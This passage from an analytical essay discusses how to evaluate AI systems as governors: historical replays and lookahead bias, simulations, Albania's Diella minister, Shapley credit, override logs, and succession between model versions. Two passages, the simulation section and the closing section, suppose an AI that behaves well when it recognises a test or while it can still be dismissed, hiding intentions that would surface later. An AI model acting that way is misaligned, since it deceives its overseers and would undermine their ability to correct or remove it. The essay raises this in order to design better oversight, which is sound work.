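Evaluators could also give an AI only the information available at some past date and ask what it would do. In 1979, it would have to deal with high inflation and a jump in oil prices. In 2007, it would see falling US house prices and trouble at some lenders.

A replay shows what the AI would have decided but not what would have followed, since history records only the results of the decisions people actually made. In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) used language models to re-enact the Federal Reserve's interest rate meetings and judged the models partly by how closely they matched the real members. This is a good test of imitation, but using it to judge governing could reward an AI for repeating mistakes. Barnichon and Mesters found, for example, that the post-war Federal Reserve hardly reacted to rising inflation expectations.

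The more basic problem is that the AI's training data already contain what happened next. A model that recognizes the autumn of 2007 may also have learned that Lehman Brothers collapsed a year later. If it strengthened the banks for that reason, it would appear to have predicted the crisis.

Evidence from forecasting suggests this problem is large. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as good as standard benchmarks when it was asked to forecast from past dates, but its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how far a Llama model's forecasts about companies reflected memorized outcomes. The measure was clearly positive for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the data ended.

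*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a model to forget later information does not reliably work. Even a model that tried to comply might confuse what people knew at the time with what they learned later. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that language models blend the first published version of an economic statistic with later revisions. They also report that, for any given date, a model is likely to treat some figures as available before their release.

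Evaluators can disguise historical data by changing names and dates and rescaling the numbers. But a housing slump that spreads through complex mortgage securities is recognizable under any name, and removing those details would deprive the governor of information it needs. To test the disguise, evaluators can ask the AI to guess the country and year. A correct guess means the disguise has failed, although a wrong one does not prove that it worked.

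Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before the replay begins. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, some of which are early enough for a replay of 2007. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and confirms that they become worse at predicting text from after their cutoffs. For earlier periods, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of older text in *A Language Model from 1913*, and a model called Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. None of these models suits a replay of 1979, because text up to 1999 reveals how the inflation ended and text from before 1930 contains nothing about the postwar economy.

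These models are also much weaker than the AI systems anyone would consider for government. DatedGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Talkie has 13 billion. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accepts that date limits necessarily reduce performance. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at recognizing answers that fit a period, but could not match commercial models at writing their own.

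A date-limited model is a different system from the AI governor, so a good replay by that model would be little evidence about the governor. Date-limited models are more useful for measuring contamination. If an ordinary model of similar size does much better in the 2007 replay, memory of the crisis probably explains part of the gap. The governor may have memorized more about the crisis than either model.

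The cleanest replay uses only events from after the AI's training data end. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that this removes the bias completely but leaves only a short period to test. Developers who replace a model within months might have only two or three quarterly growth figures to test it on. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids contamination by asking about economic statistics before their release. An AI could likewise record what it would do each month while human ministers govern. That record would be free of hindsight, but it would accumulate only in real time.

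### Decisions that simulation can support

Failing a simulated term is stronger evidence about a governor than passing one. Suppose 90 percent of good governors pass, but so do 50 percent of poor ones, because the simulator misses many of their faults. By Bayes' rule, a failure shifts the odds towards "poor" by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5, while a pass shifts them towards "good" by a factor of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Repeating the test in the same simulator would add little, since it would probably miss the same faults again. An AI might also recognize the test and behave better than it would in office.

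A country can therefore reasonably reject an AI that, in simulation, repeatedly fails to pay pensions or ignores a growing debt. It should be more careful about rejecting one for low simulated growth, because the simulator may be wrong about the effects of the AI's policies.

Simulation is also good for comparing model versions. If two versions govern through the same thousand simulated terms and follow similar policies, most of the simulator's errors affect both and cancel out in the comparison. If the new version then performs much worse than the old one, that would be a good reason to delay the update. The errors do not cancel if the new version favours policies whose effects the simulator predicts badly, so evaluators should first check how far the two versions' decisions differ.

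A simulated record becomes more convincing as real experiments confirm parts of the simulator. Checking its predictions for national growth would take as long as judging a governor by real results, but smaller effects can be measured sooner. A government could give payments to randomly chosen households and learn within months whether simulated households spend a similar share. Results from real provinces could test larger parts of the model. No experiment of this kind can show how a country would respond to a war or a new constitution, so even a thousand successful simulated terms would be weak grounds for letting an AI decide on either.

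## Does the credit belong to the AI, its officials or an earlier model?

Even if evaluators could show that a country did better under an AI governor, they would still have to work out who or what deserved the credit. The AI would work with officials who could help, correct or obstruct it, and a newer model would probably replace it before long. Albania, the first country to give an AI the title of minister, shows how hard it can be to assign credit.

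### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use its online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

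A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that the system had a real role in decisions. In a video that Rama played to parliament, the avatar said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." The decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers, and it made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system.

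By late 2026, Diella had made no known procurement decisions that could be judged. On 10 November, Rama said in Paris that he was aiming for procurement entirely with AI (24 Orë, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, 2026). A week later, the government used Diella's avatar to help present a new procurement model (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). According to the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama said that technology would support every stage but that humans would still make the decisions (*Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, 2026). Work on the new electronic system was only about to start.

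Diella is therefore not an AI governor. If procurement improves, however, the government could easily credit its AI minister.

### Rival explanations for cleaner tenders

Albanian procurement was changing long before Diella. Rama said the share of procedures without open competition fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent in 2025. That measure could hardly show any benefit from Diella, since it can fall by only 2.4 more percentage points.

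Several other changes could also make tenders cleaner over the next few years:

- **Central purchasing.** A specialised public body will buy on behalf of ministries, with six months of technical support from the United Nations, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.
- **New law.** The government is bringing its procurement rules into line with those of the European Union.
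- **Prosecutions.** In October 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, alleging that she manipulated procurement for a €190 million tunnel project, as International IDEA reported in *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, counts 30 former high officials facing prosecution in corruption cases and 10 convictions. Officials who fear prison may run fairer tenders with or without an AI.

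If all these changes arrive together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. A lottery among purchasing offices, like the one for provinces, could isolate the AI's effect, because all the offices would have the same law, central purchasing body and prosecutors.

Evaluators would also need trustworthy records, and the agency that built Diella is under criminal investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* (2026) gives a similar account, but both articles draw on one investigation by the Organized Crime and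 Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, so neither independently confirms the other.

Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and the accusations do not show that the system is corrupt. But DW reports that the same agency oversees it. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An outside body should hold the logs, because an audit would be unreliable if the people under suspicion could edit them.

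### The Shapley value

A fair comparison between offices would show what adding the AI achieved, but not how to divide the credit between the AI and the people who work with it. Suppose an AI without a civil service would save only €10 million a year on government contracts, because nobody would inspect deliveries or negotiate with suppliers. The civil service without the AI would save €20 million, and together they save €100 million.

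The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. A party's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all the possible orders. If the AI joins first, it adds €10 million. If it joins second, it adds the difference between €100 million and €20 million. Its share is therefore

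½ × 10 + ½ × (100 − 20) = €45 million,

and the civil service's share is

½ × 20 + ½ × (100 − 10) = €55 million.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares. A party that never adds anything gets nothing. If the parties work on two separate projects, each party's overall share is the sum of its shares in the two.

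With two parties, the rule gives each what it could achieve alone plus half of the remaining €70 million. Neither could have produced any of that €70 million without the other, so no measurement can show who earned it, and dividing it equally is a judgement about fairness. Dividing the whole €100 million in proportion to what each party could achieve alone would also be a judgement about fairness, and it would give the AI only a third.

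The Shapley value also does not predict what would happen if one party left. The table compares the team above with one where either party could achieve most of the result alone.

| Savings in € millions a year | Little apart, much together | Either can do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 80 |
| Civil service alone | 20 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| AI's Shapley value | 45 | 45 |
| Loss if the AI leaves | 80 | 10 |
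| Loss if the civil service leaves | 90 | 20 |

The AI gets €45 million of the credit in both teams, but removing it would reduce savings by €80 million in the first and €10 million in the second. A government deciding whether to keep the AI needs to know that loss. If it is deciding whether the AI could run procurement without officials, it needs to know how much the AI would save alone. The first team's record of saving €100 million a year could lead a government to give sole control to an AI that would save €10 million by itself.

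The joint record contains only the €100 million. To estimate the other figures, we would have to observe each party working without the other, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional party. An AI, a central purchasing body, foreign advisers, a new law and active prosecutors can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and only a few of these will occur in Albania.

### Human overrides

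Logs of human overrides can show part of what the AI contributes without removing anyone from the process. But if officials accept 95 of every 100 recommendations, it would be a mistake to credit the AI with 95 percent of the results, because the officials might have made many of the same choices anyway.

Evaluators could test how much the AI changes officials' decisions by drawing 100 contract decisions at random and having officials record their own choice before they see the AI's. Suppose the officials agree with the AI in 80 cases, switch to its choice in 15 and overrule it in five. The AI has then changed only 15 of the 100 decisions. Its effect on these contracts depends on whether those 15 turned out better than the officials' original choices would have.

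A low override rate is weak evidence of good recommendations. The reviewers may have stopped checking, as Weber and Taneja noted about their office assistant. The AI may also have learned which proposals officials reject and stopped making them, in which case the officials still shape the results even though they rarely intervene. A high rate can also mislead, because corrupt officials would often overrule an honest AI.

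Comparing the results of accepted and rejected recommendations can also make helpful officials look harmful, because they may overrule the AI mainly on difficult projects. Suppose contracts run 10 percent over budget when officials follow the AI and 30 percent over when they overrule it. If the overruled contracts are mostly for projects such as tunnels, where the AI's choice would have run 50 percent over, the officials saved money. For small contracts, a lottery could decide whether each override takes effect, which would make the comparison fair.

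Counting overrides also leaves out how much each one matters. Suppose 999 accepted recommendations each save €20,000 compared with what officials would have chosen, and one override stops a contract that would have lost €50 million. The AI determined 99.9 percent of the decisions, but the single override produced about 71 percent of the benefit. A government that abolished the veto because officials almost never used it would lose most of that benefit.

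### Records that outlast the model

Evaluators must also decide which AI model deserves credit for the record. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the agency built the chatbot Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency could replace the underlying language model while keeping the minister's name, face and title.

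Developers now release models far faster than anyone could judge them as governors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks that November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). If a country installed a new version every five months, a six-year record would cover about 14 versions. The 24 years needed to detect a 1.5-point effect on growth in an established democracy would cover about 58 versions. Many results would also arrive after the version that caused them had been replaced.

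A country could keep one version of the model in office for the whole test, which would make the model's record easier to interpret. But by the end the model would be years out of date and attackers would have had years to find its weaknesses, so few governments would want to promote it.

A government could instead let the versions change and attribute the record to the developer and its update process, much as the Federal Reserve's record covers several chairs. That record helps the government decide whether to keep using the developer, but it does not show that the next update is safe.

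### When a new version can inherit a record

A successor should inherit more of its predecessor's record the more closely their effects on the country are likely to match. In the six-year case, with 3 points of yearly noise and the spread found among human leaders, the AI's estimated effect was 1.2 points of growth a year. The table shows what this implies for a successor at different correlations between the two versions' effects.

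| Correlation between the two versions' effects | Estimated effect of the successor, in points a year | Chance that it is better than an average leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.2 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0 | 50% |

These figures leave out any general improvement from one version to the next and cover only one update. If each version's effect has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous version's effect, and there is no other link between them, the correlation between the first version's effect and that of its fourteenth successor is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23.

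Nobody knows the real correlation for AI governors, but evaluators can test how similarly two versions decide:

- **Replay old cases.** Evaluators give both versions the briefings on which the old one acted and compare the decisions. They should also run the old version twice, since it may not always agree with itself.
- **Change one fact.** The altered briefings that measure one AI's reactions to shocks can also show whether two versions react alike.
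- **Run both at once.** The new version records what it would do for several months while the old one governs, which rules out hindsight.

Evaluators should weight disagreements by their stakes, because two versions could agree on 99 percent of cases and still differ on whether to rescue a bank. If 300 randomly chosen briefings produce no serious disagreement, the rule of three puts the rate of such disagreements below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For a governor that handles 1,000 briefings a year, that still allows up to about ten.

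A country usually installs a new version of its AI governor because it expects different and better decisions. A successor that always agreed with its predecessor could inherit the whole record, but there would be little reason to install it. A reasonable compromise is to let the new version inherit authority over the kinds of decision on which the two closely agree. Its other decisions would need human approval at first, while it builds its own record. The same comparison should follow any major change in the AI's instructions, tools or data, since these can alter its decisions as much as a new model can.

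A successor model should inherit a bad record under the same rules as a good one. Otherwise a developer could claim continuity with the earlier model only when its record was good.

### Promotion to a different job

Even if the model never changes, success in one role may not carry over to a more powerful one. The Peter principle holds that organisations promote people for doing their current job well until they reach a job they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, using data on sales workers at 131 companies.

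The companies were more likely to promote their best salespeople. But each doubling of a new manager's earlier sales was associated with about 7.5 percent lower sales by the people they managed. By that estimate, a manager who had sold four times as much as another would have a team that sold about 14 percent less.

Companies may have overlooked weaknesses in their top sellers that would have ruled out anyone else, so this does not mean that being good at selling makes someone a bad manager. Experience of working with colleagues on sales was a better sign of a good manager. Benson, Li and Shue also note that promoting top sellers might still be worthwhile if the hope of promotion makes everyone sell more. That defence is weaker for an AI, which might work just as well without the prospect of more power.

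How relevant an AI's track record is to a new job depends on how much the job changes. An AI that has approved contracts worth up to €1 million would do much the same work if the limit rose to €2 million. If it moved from judging bids to deciding what the country should buy, it would need to weigh hospitals against roads, and its record on bids would be weak evidence of how well it could do that. Evaluators should therefore choose evidence from work that resembles the new job. For instance, the AI could draft spending plans for ministers to compare with their own before it controls any money.

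### Good behaviour under observation

An AI might also govern well only until parliament gives up the power to dismiss it. Until then, good results are about as likely from such an AI as from a trustworthy one, so even a twenty-year record of outcomes cannot rule this out. Researchers could look for other evidence by examining the AI's internal workings or giving it apparent opportunities to escape oversight, though it might recognise such a test. The uncertainty matters less in a country that keeps a working power of dismissal, because such an AI would continue to govern well there.
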